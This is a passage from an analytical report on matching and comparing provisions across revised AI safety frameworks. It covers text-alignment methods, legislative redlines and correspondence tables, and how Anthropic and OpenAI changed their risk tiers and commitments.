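| **send** | 0 | **2** | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **results** | 0 | 1 | 1 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
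| **to** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **5** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **the** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| **board** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | **9** | 8 |

"Send" matches "send" for 2 points. "Test" has no match, so the score drops to 1. The next four words match and raise it to 9, the highest score in the table. Adding "yearly" would lower it to 8, so the alignment ends at "board". Tracing back from the 9 until the score reaches 0 recovers the matching passages, "send results to the board" and "send test results to the board".

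The alignment finds the right passage despite the inserted word. But it starts just after the word that turned a duty into an option, so a program that displayed only the aligned text would hide the most important change.

### Tracing provisions between bills in Congress

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used local alignment to trace where the text of American laws came from. Congress often passes long laws that absorb parts of failed bills, so the official history of a single bill can omit the origins of most of its text. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) began as a six-page proposal about mortgage subsidies for members of the armed forces.

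The researchers collected 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills introduced in the 2009–2010 Congress and divided them into 119,704 distinct sections. Comparing every section with every other would have required 7.2 billion alignments, so they kept only pairs that shared at least five sequences of ten words, after discarding very common sequences. They then ran the Smith-Waterman algorithm character by character on the remaining pairs, about 1.6 million. Each matching character added 2 points to an alignment's score, and each mismatch subtracted 1. Opening a gap subtracted 5 points and each character in it another half point, so one long insertion lowered the score less than many small ones.

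Annotators read 3,400 alignments involving the Affordable Care Act, all from the higher-scoring half, to learn which scores indicated a shared policy idea. About 16% contained a shared idea. Many others contained only boilerplate, such as standard language that sets up a commission or requires a report. The researchers trained one model to filter out boilerplate and another to classify the remaining alignments by score. Together, the models classified 92% of the alignments correctly. They found 97.3% of the shared ideas (recall), but only 65% of the alignments they flagged contained one (precision). Most false matches were boilerplate that the filter had missed, so the researchers labelled more examples to improve it.

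High recall with modest precision is a reasonable balance for checking a safety framework. An analyst can dismiss a false match after a minute of reading, while a missed match can lead to a published claim that the developer removed a promise that is still there. But the 97.3% applies only to alignments that the software had already found. If a legislator took an idea from another bill and rewrote it completely, the two sections would share no ten-word sequences, so the pair would never have reached the annotators.

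With the improved filter, Wilkerson and colleagues found that 312 of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections matched sections of earlier bills. The matches came from more than 200 bills. Every Republican in Congress opposed the law, yet Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and 22% of the matching Senate bills. Across the whole Congress, Republicans had sponsored under 9% of the non-minor bills that became law, but about a fifth of the bills whose ideas later appeared in a law.

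One of these matches shows that a correct pairing can still hide a change in how strict a duty is. A failed Senate bill required employers to give nursing mothers break time and to "make reasonable efforts to provide" a private place. The Affordable Care Act drops the reference to efforts and requires employers to provide both. The aligned passages cover 59% of the old section and 55% of the new one, and Wilkerson and colleagues are clearly right that both sections propose the same policy. But the duty to provide a place became stricter, and the algorithm treated the missing words as a gap.

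Their settings would need changing for use on single provisions. The researchers counted a pair as a shared idea only if it scored above 1,046, which requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 85 words. Anthropic's clause "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" has 76 characters, so even an exact copy would score only 152. It would also fail the earlier filter, because a 12-word clause contains only three ten-word sequences. In a long section that passed, changing one "will" to "may" would lower the score by about 17 points.

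Wilkerson and colleagues had a similar problem with tariff bills. Congress receives hundreds that are almost identical, and two may differ only in the few characters that give the thickness of a textile fibre. The researchers left these bills out of their wider analysis and recommended a stricter matching algorithm for them. Thresholds in a safety framework may also need stricter matching, since two tiers can share most of their wording and differ in one adjective.

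### Overlap of word sequences

A simpler approach breaks each provision into short overlapping sequences of words and counts how many the two have in common. The order of the sequences doesn't matter, so a sentence that moves within a provision loses only a few at its edges. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two provisions, their Jaccard similarity is the number they share divided by the number that occur in either:

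$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Containment divides by the size of one set only, and so measures how much of A is present in B:

$$C(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

The difference matters when a developer splits a provision. Suppose the old text is "The company will test every new model before release and will publish the results within thirty days." Its 17 words contain 15 three-word sequences. The developer turns it into two sentences, each with seven such sequences.

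| New sentence | Sequences shared with the old one | Jaccard similarity | Containment in the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company will test every new model before release. | 7 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| The company will publish the results within thirty days. | 6 | 6/16 = 0.38 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

If the analyst requires a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5, neither new sentence matches and the old provision looks deleted, even though both its duties survive. Each new sentence scores low because it lacks the other half of the provision. Containment gives both a high score. The analyst can also compare the two new sentences together against the old provision, and between them they contain 12 of its 15 sequences, or 80%.

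For a merger, the analyst instead measures how much of each old provision is contained in the combined new one. Containment can produce false matches for very short provisions, because a clause made up mostly of stock phrases will be largely contained in many unrelated paragraphs.

### Sentence embeddings

None of these measures can recognise that "halt" and "pause" mean much the same. Sentence embeddings are an attempt to solve that problem. A language model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train such models on pairs of related sentences, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

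$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.96. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way.

Embeddings can match sentences that share almost no words, which makes them useful when a framework has been rewritten. However, they tend to score sentences as similar for sharing a topic as well as for sharing a duty. A promise to test models for cyber risks and a description of how dangerous cyber risks are may score higher than two differently worded promises to stop training. In a document that is about catastrophic risk throughout, many unrelated provisions will look fairly similar. The same cosine score can also mean different things in different embedding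 models, so the analyst has to set a cut-off by reading examples from the frameworks being compared.

### One match each, or several

After scoring all the pairs, the analyst needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep. One-to-one assignment gives each provision at most one partner and selects the set of pairs with the highest total score. Many-to-many matching keeps every pair that scores above a cut-off.

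Suppose the developer that split its testing duty also had a second old provision: "The company will publish its safety framework within thirty days." In the new version, that has become "Staff will post the framework online within a month." These are the Jaccard similarities, again for three-word sequences:

| | New: test every model | New: publish the results | New: post the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
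| **Old: test models and publish the results** | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0 |
| **Old: publish the framework** | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 |

One-to-one assignment pairs the old testing provision with the new testing sentence, and the old duty to publish the framework with the new duty to publish the results, for a total of 0.72. The second pair is wrong because the duty to publish the results came from the old testing provision. The method could not match those two because the testing provision was already paired. The new sentence about posting the framework is left unmatched, so it looks like an addition.

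With a cut-off of 0.3, many-to-many matching correctly links the old testing provision to both of its successors. However, it finds no match for the duty to publish the framework, so it wrongly reports that duty as removed. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 brings back the wrong match from the one-to-one assignment. No cut-off above zero will find the right match, because the old and new sentences share no sequence of three words.

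One-to-one assignment matches each provision to at most one other, which prevents a stock phrase from matching ten different places. It works best when a developer has moved or renamed provisions without changing how many there are. When a developer splits or merges provisions, one provision corresponds to several. Many-to-many matching can handle those cases, but it produces more pairs for someone to check.

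Some recent systems give this choice to a language model. *ProofDiff* (2026) compares two versions of a mathematical proof and prompts a model to propose pairs or small groups of corresponding steps. The model may split or merge steps, use a step in more than one group or leave it unmatched. The system also matches some headings and statements by fixed rules, but passes these matches to the model only as hints, because two proofs of the same theorem may have little else in common.

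### Two opposite failures

Similarity scores can be low for real matches and high for false ones, because shared wording is an unreliable sign of a match. Anthropic's pause clause from version 2.2, quoted above, contains ten three-word sequences. The table compares it with two invented revisions and with words from the lead clause in version 3.0.

| Later wording | Source | Effect on the duty | Jaccard similarity |
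|---|---|---|---|
| "we may pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Invented | Becomes optional | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| "Anthropic must halt training runs while its ASL-3 protections against theft are incomplete" | Invented | Nearly the same | 0 |
| "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" | Version 3.0 | Weakened or dropped, depending on the reading | 0 |

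Any cut-off that accepted the full but harmless rewording would also accept every other pair of sentences, while the optional version, which gives up the promise, would pass most tests easily. The real clause from version 3.0 gets the same score as the harmless rewording, although Zhu judged it to be the old clause's counterpart. Embeddings would probably give the harmless rewording a much higher score, but they would probably also give the optional version a very high one, since only one word differs.

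Developers do make small changes of this kind. xAI's framework of February 2025 used "would" for its commitments, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that the August version introduced discretionary language in several places. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that the later version has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without the number or the period. On their own, the two phrases share no three-word sequence, but in an otherwise unchanged paragraph of 200 words, the same edit would leave a Jaccard similarity of about 0.95. How much an edit lowers the score therefore depends heavily on how much surrounding text the analyst includes in the comparison.

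To catch rewording, the analyst should set a low similarity cut-off, add embeddings or a language model to the search, and read the top few candidates for every provision that still seems unmatched. To catch small edits, the analyst should compare each matched pair again, even those with high scores, checking the words that determine what the provision requires: "will", "may", "not", "unless", numbers, dates and names of tiers.

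### Accuracy on legal texts

Recent studies that needed to connect old and new laws have often used tables that people compiled. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) deals with French court decisions that may cite the Civil Code by its numbering from before or after a 2016 reform. The study built a table of about 150 article pairs from official sources and acknowledges that the table is incomplete, partly because the reform changed the substance of some articles as well as their numbers. For the Chinese Civil Code, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) takes links for all 1,260 articles from a published comparison volume. Neither study therefore tests how well an algorithm can find the matches.

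Zhu used a Claude model to trace and code 710 commitments in safety frameworks, then repeated the procedure three times. The runs agreed closely on what had happened to each commitment, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But no person other than Zhu coded the commitments independently, so the figure measures how consistent the runs were, and they could all have made the same mistake.

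In *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, Bui and Tran Minh (2026) used an algorithm to match articles in Vietnam's labour codes of 2012 and 2019 by the Jaccard similarity of their three-word sequences. The two codes share 178 article numbers, but for 155 of these the old and new texts had a similarity below 0.25, so the same number usually did not mean the same content. Annual leave, for example, moved from Article 111 to Article 113, and Article 111 now covers weekly breaks. When Bui and Tran Minh ignored the numbers and looked for similar text anywhere in the new code, 113 of the 186 old articles they could compare had a successor with a similarity of at least 0.3, and 92 of those 113 had a new number.

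These are counts of matches, and Bui and Tran Minh don't report how many a lawyer would accept. They do describe the limits of a related test, which measures the containment of five-word sequences to check whether a legal answer quotes the article it cites. The test rejects correct paraphrases and accepts quotations used out of context. The comparison of the two codes has the same weakness. It finds no successor for 73 old articles, and the scores can't distinguish repealed articles from rewritten ones.

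## How legislatures, lawyers and developers record moved provisions

Whoever moves a provision usually knows where it went, and if they record the move, later readers don't need an algorithm to estimate it. Lawyers mostly use redlines. Legislatures use something similar for small amendments and add tables of old and new provisions when they reorganise a whole law. AI developers have adopted redlines for some revisions but have not adopted these tables.

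### How a redline shows a move

A redline shows the old and new wording in one text, usually with deletions struck through and insertions underlined. Lawyers exchange redlines with each draft of a contract so the other side can see what has changed without rereading everything.

If an author turns on change tracking, the word processor records each edit as it happens. Otherwise, a comparison program can work out the edits from the two finished files, much as diff does. Microsoft Word can mark moves with either method. By default, it marks the passage with a green double strikethrough in its old place and a green double underline in its new one. Word's file format also gives the two ends of a move a shared name so software can link them. In a PDF, the reader has only the lines and colours to match them.

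Word doesn't mark every move. Users can turn the feature off, and an author who deletes a sentence and retypes it elsewhere leaves an ordinary deletion and an ordinary insertion. Comparison software can also fail to connect the two passages if the wording has changed. Suppose the developer in the toy framework moves its testing duty and also weakens it. The redline could look like either of these rows, with insertions in bold:

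| Software's reading | Under "Testing" | Under "Oversight" |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated sentences | ~~The company will test every new model before release.~~ | **The company may test every new model before release.** |
| A move with an edit | (Moved to "Oversight") | (Moved from "Testing") The company ~~will~~ **may** test every new model before release. |

Both rows are accurate, but only the second draws attention to the important word, "may". In the first, it is one of nine new words, and a reader has to remember the deleted sentence to notice that the wording has become weaker.

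A redline also covers only the files being compared. If a developer moves a commitment to a companion document, the framework's redline shows the commitment as deleted.

### Comparative prints in Congress

American bills often amend a statute by listing edits to its text. A bill might direct that "shall" replace "may" in a certain section, which means little to anyone who doesn't have the statute open. The House of Representatives adopted the Ramseyer rule in 1929 to deal with this. The rule, named after Representative Christian Ramseyer of Iowa, is now part of House Rule XIII. When a committee reports a bill that would repeal or amend a statute, its report must include the text that the bill would repeal and a comparative print of the sections it would amend. The print shows omitted words in black brackets, new words in italics and unchanged law in ordinary type.

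A later provision, in House Rule XXI, requires the House to post a searchable comparative print on a public website before it considers such a bill. If the text has changed since the committee reported it, the House must also post a document showing the differences.

These prints handle redesignation well. If a bill inserts a new subsection (b) and redesignates the old subsection (b) as (c), the print brackets the old letter and italicises the new one but leaves the subsection's text in ordinary type, so the reader can see that the bill keeps it. This works because the bill explicitly redesignates the subsection. If a bill instead repeals a sentence in one statute and enacts the same sentence in another, the print shows brackets in one place and italics in the other but doesn't link the two.

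A developer that replaces its whole framework gives no such instructions. Readers get two complete texts and have to work out what became of each provision.

### Tables from old law to new

When lawmakers reorganise a large body of law, officials also prepare tables, because a print full of brackets and italics would be hard to use. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel maintains the United States Code, which arranges federal law by subject. The office publishes disposition tables that give the new location of each old section and mark the sections that Congress repealed or the revisers left out.

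Sometimes only a provision's location changes. In 2014 the Office of the Law Revision Counsel moved federal voting laws into a new title of the United States Code. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting, went from section 1973 of title 42 to section 10301 of title 52, although the Act had not changed. In other cases Congress re-enacts a whole title as new law, and the wording may change even if Congress intends to keep the meaning.

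British consolidation Acts combine older statutes on a subject into one, with at most minor changes to the law. They usually come with a table of destinations, which shows where each old provision went, and a table of origins, which shows where each new one came from. In the table of origins, the entry "drafting" marks a provision that the drafters added only to make the new Act work as a single text.

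Both tables are useful because each can include provisions that the other omits. A table of origins omits any provision that Parliament dropped, since nothing in the new Act came from it. Entirely new provisions don't appear in a table of destinations because they have no source in the old law.

The European Union often recasts a directive, replacing it with a single new text that contains both the amendments and the unchanged provisions. The new directive normally ends with a correlation table, where a dash shows that a provision has no equivalent in the other directive. Under a standard clause, readers must treat references to the old directive as references to the new one and use the table to find the right article. The table therefore has a legal function in redirecting citations, but it does not establish that two articles mean the same thing.

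### What a real table leaves undecided

The Treaty of Lisbon, which took effect in 2009, renumbered the European Union's founding treaties and included a table of equivalences. The rows below cover the Treaty establishing the European Community, which Lisbon renamed the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

| Old number | New number | Footnote in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, paragraph 1 (repealed) | | Replaced, in substance, by Articles 3 to 6 |
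| Article 3, paragraph 2 | Article 8 | |
| Article 4 (moved) | Article 119 | |
| Article 153, paragraph 2 (moved) | Article 12 | |
| Article 153, paragraphs 1, 3, 4 and 5 | Article 169 | |

The treaty's drafters split Article 153, which dealt with consumer protection. They moved its second paragraph, which required the Community to consider consumers in all its policies, to the general principles near the front of the treaty, and kept the other paragraphs together. The table records the split by giving the second paragraph its own row.

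The row for Article 3, paragraph 1, is less helpful. That paragraph listed the Community's activities, including "a system ensuring that competition in the internal market is not distorted". The footnote points to Articles 3 to 6, which set out how much power the Union has in each policy area. Article 3 mentions competition rules, but none of the four articles contains the phrase about undistorted competition. At France's request, the negotiators had moved it from the main text to a protocol, a separate document annexed to the treaties, but the row doesn't mention this protocol.

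Lawyers then disagreed about whether competition had lost some of its standing. Protocols have the same legal force as the treaties, but undistorted competition no longer appeared among the Union's stated aims. In its 2011 *TeliaSonera* judgment, the Court of Justice read the protocol together with the treaty's article on the internal market and treated undistorted competition as still part of that market. The table could not have settled the disagreement because it had no column for a provision's importance, and "in substance" left readers to work out which parts of the old paragraph had survived.

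The label "moved" records only a change of place. The provision's wording may also have changed, and its effect may differ because of the provisions now around it. When a legislature re-enacts a law, courts have presumptions that help answer such questions, but a reader can't answer them from a table of moved provisions alone.

### Redlines and changelogs from AI developers

Zhu found 19 revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers and sorted them by how the developers documented the changes. Five had a redline, six had an itemised changelog, and four had only a prose explanation. The other four, all by xAI, had no account of the changes.

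All five redlines are Anthropic's, and the latest is for version 3.4. The 3.0 rewrite has no redline, although in version 2.2 Anthropic had promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Anthropic's account of the rewrite, including the blog post that the changelog refers to, is more than 14,000 words long, but Zhu finds only three separate items in it.

Those three items are hard to reconcile with a promise to record "any differences". Almost every line of the policy had changed, so no readable changelog could have listed every difference. But Anthropic could have listed what happened to each commitment, since Zhu traced them in only 69 rows.

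The promise to keep a changelog has changed slightly. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to update the public text before any changes took effect. By version 3.1, Anthropic could publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a twelve-item changelog, but a reader who relied on it to match the framework with the Beta version could mistake a renamed report and a split category for new ones. In one item, OpenAI announces that it is establishing Capabilities Reports but doesn't mention that they used to be the Preparedness Scorecard. Two other items list AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation among the new categories. OpenAI explains only in a box in the body of the framework that all three came from an older category, Model Autonomy.

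The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns readers not to rely on this changelog because it is incomplete. He doesn't list the gaps, but elsewhere in the essay he objects to the loss of "unknown unknowns", which the Beta had treated as a risk category, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentions that change. Zhu found that the changelog also omits a footnote in version 2. Under that footnote, a model derived from one below the High threshold, for example by fine-tuning, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

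OpenAI introduces its changelog with the words "Key changes include", so it doesn't claim to list every change. This makes the changelog a poor basis for matching, because a provision it doesn't mention may be unchanged, or may have changed in a way OpenAI considered too minor to list.

Some changelog entries are also more useful than others. When Meta relaxed its response to high-risk models, its changelog gave both the old measure and the new one. Microsoft's changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would know that the interval between discussions of the framework had changed, but not that it had doubled.

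Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label or at the same web address. Most of the edits were trivial, but two of those in Meta's version 1.1 were material. In one, Meta deleted "match or" from its description of which models the framework covered, so a model had to exceed the capabilities of current frontier models, rather than match them, to be covered. An analyst therefore needs to save a dated copy of each file, because "version 1.1" may refer to more than one text.

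### Fifteen marked passages between versions 3.0 and 3.1

Zhu tested how much a redline reveals by tracing all 61 commitments through a revision that came with one, from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.1. The redline contains 15 marked passages. Six are editorial, including the new version number and date and two one-word insertions. The other nine produce five material changes. Zhu coded four of these as weakenings and one as an addition.

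The redline marks all five changes. Anthropic also described the revision in prose, on its policy page and in the policy's own changelog, and these descriptions are less complete:

| Where a reader looks | Material changes fully identified | Subject named, but not the direction | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two prose descriptions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The redline and both descriptions | 5 | 0 | 0 |

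The second row slightly overstates what was identified, because Zhu counts a change as identified whenever a redline marks it. For two of the five changes, Anthropic published nothing that states whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. One concerns how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, a subject the changelog mentions without describing the change. The other affects which internal models a Risk Report must cover, and neither prose description mentions it. In version 3.1, Anthropic includes an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of models covered by a previous Risk Report. To tell whether that rule is stricter than the old one, a reader has to compare the marked wording and work out which models each version would include.

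This was an easy case for a redline because most of the text around each edit was familiar. Zhu coded 56 of the 61 commitments as unchanged. The case shows that a redline can expose changes missing from a developer's summary, at least when the revision is small.

### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. Zhu points out that the Act doesn't define "material modification".

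The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter must assess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The company must give the EU's AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

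| Duty when a framework changes | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the revised text | Yes, within 30 days of a material modification | Only a summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Explain why it changed | Yes | Yes, in a changelog |
| Describe how it changed | No | Yes, in a changelog |
| Provide a redline | No | No |
| Provide a correspondence table | No | No |

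The Code comes closer to requiring a useful record, because a developer can hardly describe how a framework changed without mentioning some of the changes. A demanding regulator might argue that a developer that completely rewrites its framework should describe where the old commitments went. But the Code doesn't specify how detailed the changelog must be, and Zhu argues that a line about a whole class of commitments would comply. The changelog might also go only to the AI Office, because the Code doesn't require companies to publish the full framework.

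It is also unclear which document the California duty covers. In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. One of these is its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Zhu, Anthropic promises in that framework to provide a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Anthropic may therefore think that a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy alone doesn't trigger the Act. But the Act's broad definition of a framework covers documented technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which seems to describe the policy too.

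The compliance document's changelog describes four versions published between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer on the site that had hosted them. The March 2026 entry reports revised risk tiers in all four of the document's risk categories. Without the December text, outsiders can't check how the tiers changed.

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Such a list would be clearly better than a justification. Zhu also suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty, but Anthropic published one for version 3.1 and still left the direction of two changes unstated. A redline would be even less adequate for a rewrite, because readers would first have to match each deletion with its insertion.

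### A sketch for Anthropic's rewrite

A correspondence table would supply those pairings. The row below is an example for the change from version 2.2 to version 3.0, using a provision that is hard to classify.

| Provision in 2.2 | Counterpart in 3.0 | Relation | Change in content | Force | Developer's account | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3.1: assess a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | Section 3.1: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | One to one, in part | The compute trigger is gone; a duty to assess a model has become a duty to report on risk | "Will" in both | Gives the new interval, but not the loss of the compute trigger | Both determine when Anthropic must take a fresh look at its models' dangers |

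The two provisions have the same section number by coincidence. Section 3.1 was "Preliminary Assessment" in version 2.2 and is "Scope and Timing", under Risk Reports, in version 3.0.

The match is debatable, so the last column records the reason for it, which lets readers see where they disagree. Zhu first recorded the old provision as removed, then changed the verdict to weakened after a language model paired it with the Risk Report schedule in two of three repeat runs. Someone who thinks the old provision was mainly about sudden jumps in capability could reasonably prefer the first verdict, since a fixed schedule doesn't respond to a jump.

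The row might also need a second counterpart if the table ran to a later version. In version 3.1, Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Like the old compute trigger, this clause is meant to catch a jump in capability. But it depends on a judgement rather than a number, and it applies at public release, whereas the old rule could require an assessment earlier.

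Even with a row for every old commitment, this table would omit the 26 commitments in version 3.0 for which Zhu found no earlier counterpart. A complete record would therefore need a second table, like the British table of origins, listing each provision of version 3.0 with its earlier counterpart, if any.

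## Renamed tiers and tiers that keep their name but change meaning

Other provisions use a tier's name as shorthand for its definition when they specify which models a duty covers. If a developer redefines the tier, all of those duties change, even if their wording stays the same. Renaming the tier without redefining it changes none of them, although a redline will show an edit wherever the name appears.

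### The substitution test

An analyst can tell a renamed tier from one whose meaning has changed by taking a duty from the new version, replacing the tier's name with its old definition, and checking whether this changes which models the duty covers or what it requires. If neither changes, the developer has only renamed the tier.

Suppose a company must get its board's approval before it releases a Tier 2 model. The table shows three invented revisions.

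| Revision | Old definition | New definition | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Tier 2: can help a novice make a weapon | Elevated: can help a novice make a weapon | None |
| Regrading | Tier 1: can help only an expert. Tier 2: can help a novice | Elevated: can help an expert or a novice | Now covers models that help only experts |
| Same name, new content | Tier 2: can help a novice make a weapon | Tier 2: can help a novice more than a textbook would | No longer covers models that only match a textbook |

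In a regrading, the developer redraws the boundaries of the whole scale, so some models land in a tier with different duties.

Anthropic's policy has real examples of the first and third rows. The threshold called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 is called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in version 3.4. The definition is the same word for word, so restoring the old one changes nothing.

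Anthropic kept the name of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but rewrote the definition. In February 2026 the threshold covered systems that could significantly help threat actors make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July it covered systems that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. The revision removed Anthropic's duties under this threshold for models that significantly help a team build a far more destructive weapon but can't replace the specialist, and added duties for models that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. In its changelog, Anthropic says the revision is meant to "better track the threat model of concern" and doesn't mention either effect.

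A definition can also change through a cross-reference. The clause about delaying development when Anthropic is in the lead has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4. But it applies only to "highly capable" models, a term tied to the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has revised that threshold, so the clause now covers different models.

The test detects only changes in definitions. It would miss Meta's switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", because there Meta changed the duties attached to the High tier. The analyst therefore has to compare duties as well. Zhu does so, treating renumbered levels as unchanged only if the commitments keep the same force and scope.

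### OpenAI's levels before and after safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grades each risk category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a Low model gives attackers meaningful help only with tasks other than programming, such as translation. A Medium model makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks. A High model can develop valuable exploits against well-protected targets without human help, or carry out an entire operation from a detailed strategy. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

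Version 2 keeps the names High and Critical but changes what they mean. In the Beta they are risk levels, and OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on each model before and after adding mitigations (its word for safeguards), so a model might score High before and Medium after. In version 2 they are capability thresholds. OpenAI tests for them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, so a model that reaches High stays High whatever safeguards the company adds.

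| | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| What they grade | Risk, by describing what a model can do | Capability |
| When they apply | Before and after safeguards | Before safeguards |
| Rule for deployment | The model must be Medium or below after safeguards | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
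| Rule for further development | The model must be High or below after safeguards | A Critical model needs such safeguards during development |

The Beta's definitions already described capabilities, so the switch from "risk" to "capability" matters less than the loss of the second score, which rated a model after safeguards. High in version 2 corresponds to High before safeguards in the Beta. Both versions let OpenAI deploy such a model, though the Beta required safeguards to bring it down to Medium first. The Beta prohibits deployment only if the model is still High after safeguards. An analyst who overlooks the lost score and matches High with High will therefore misread the deployment rules as changing from a ban to a permission.

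OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because, according to its changelog, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is an odd description of Medium, which was the highest level at which the company could deploy a model. But OpenAI could have written the old rule as "below High" and covered the same models, so removing the two names did not by itself change any duty. Mowshowitz acknowledges the argument that the lower levels did nothing, since every new model would be at least Low and everyone had agreed that OpenAI could release Medium ones. He replies that they helped people think about how capable different models were. OpenAI's scorecard would also have recorded a model's rise from Low to Medium before the model reached a level that restricted its release.

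### Boundaries that moved

Some of the levels that remain in OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework moved on the scale, although *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the revision "streamlined" the levels, which suggests that it only shortened the scale.

In the Beta, a model could become Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only for many well-protected, critical systems in the real world. Any model that meets the old description also meets the new one, but some models could meet only the new one. OpenAI therefore made the framework stricter by making it easier for a model to count as Critical.

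The change may have mattered for Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. When OpenAI confirmed them in September, it cited an ability that extended to many well-protected systems, but not to all software. That ability fits the 2025 wording of the clause but would not have met the Beta wording. Astra could still have been Critical under the Beta's other clause, on new kinds of attack, which OpenAI kept.

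In biology, the Critical tier became narrower. Under the Beta, a model was Critical if its help enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known biological threat. Version 2 has no such clause at Critical, so the same model would only be High. The Beta would have stopped OpenAI from developing it further until safeguards brought it down to High. Version 2 lets development continue under strong security and requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment.

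The Beta also classed a model as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of worse threats. In version 2, a model that helps experts develop a novel threat is classed as Critical if the threat is highly dangerous. If the threat is weaker, that help alone no longer places the model in either tier.

OpenAI tightened one tier and loosened others, so a single row for "High and Critical retained" would be misleading. Each tier needs its own row in each category.

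### Does "sufficiently minimize" restate the old deployment rule?

Both deployment rules set out when OpenAI may deploy a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, so the later rule clearly corresponds to the earlier one. It is less clear whether OpenAI changed only the wording or also what the rule requires.

There is a good case that it did. Both rules let OpenAI release a dangerous model only with protections in place. Both versions also leave the decision to OpenAI's leadership, and the board can reverse it. The old threshold was also less exact than it looks. In the Beta's deployment rule, OpenAI (2023) noted that limiting a model to trusted parties could count as a mitigation. Such a limit doesn't change the model's test results, so OpenAI must have expected to decide partly by judgement whether a model was back at Medium.

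The new rule may even be stricter. OpenAI now calls rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". Such a model might score Medium because it refuses the test questions, although an attacker with a clever prompt could still get dangerous help from it. The Beta tried to address this by testing for the worst known case, but testing the model alone can't establish whether monitoring would catch the attacker. Under version 2, OpenAI identifies the ways severe harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each and measures how well they work.

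However, OpenAI published a definition of Medium but not of "sufficiently". An outsider who saw the test results could have argued that a model was still High after safeguards and that OpenAI had broken its rule. Showing that the company had not sufficiently minimised a risk would be much harder. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects to the missing level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

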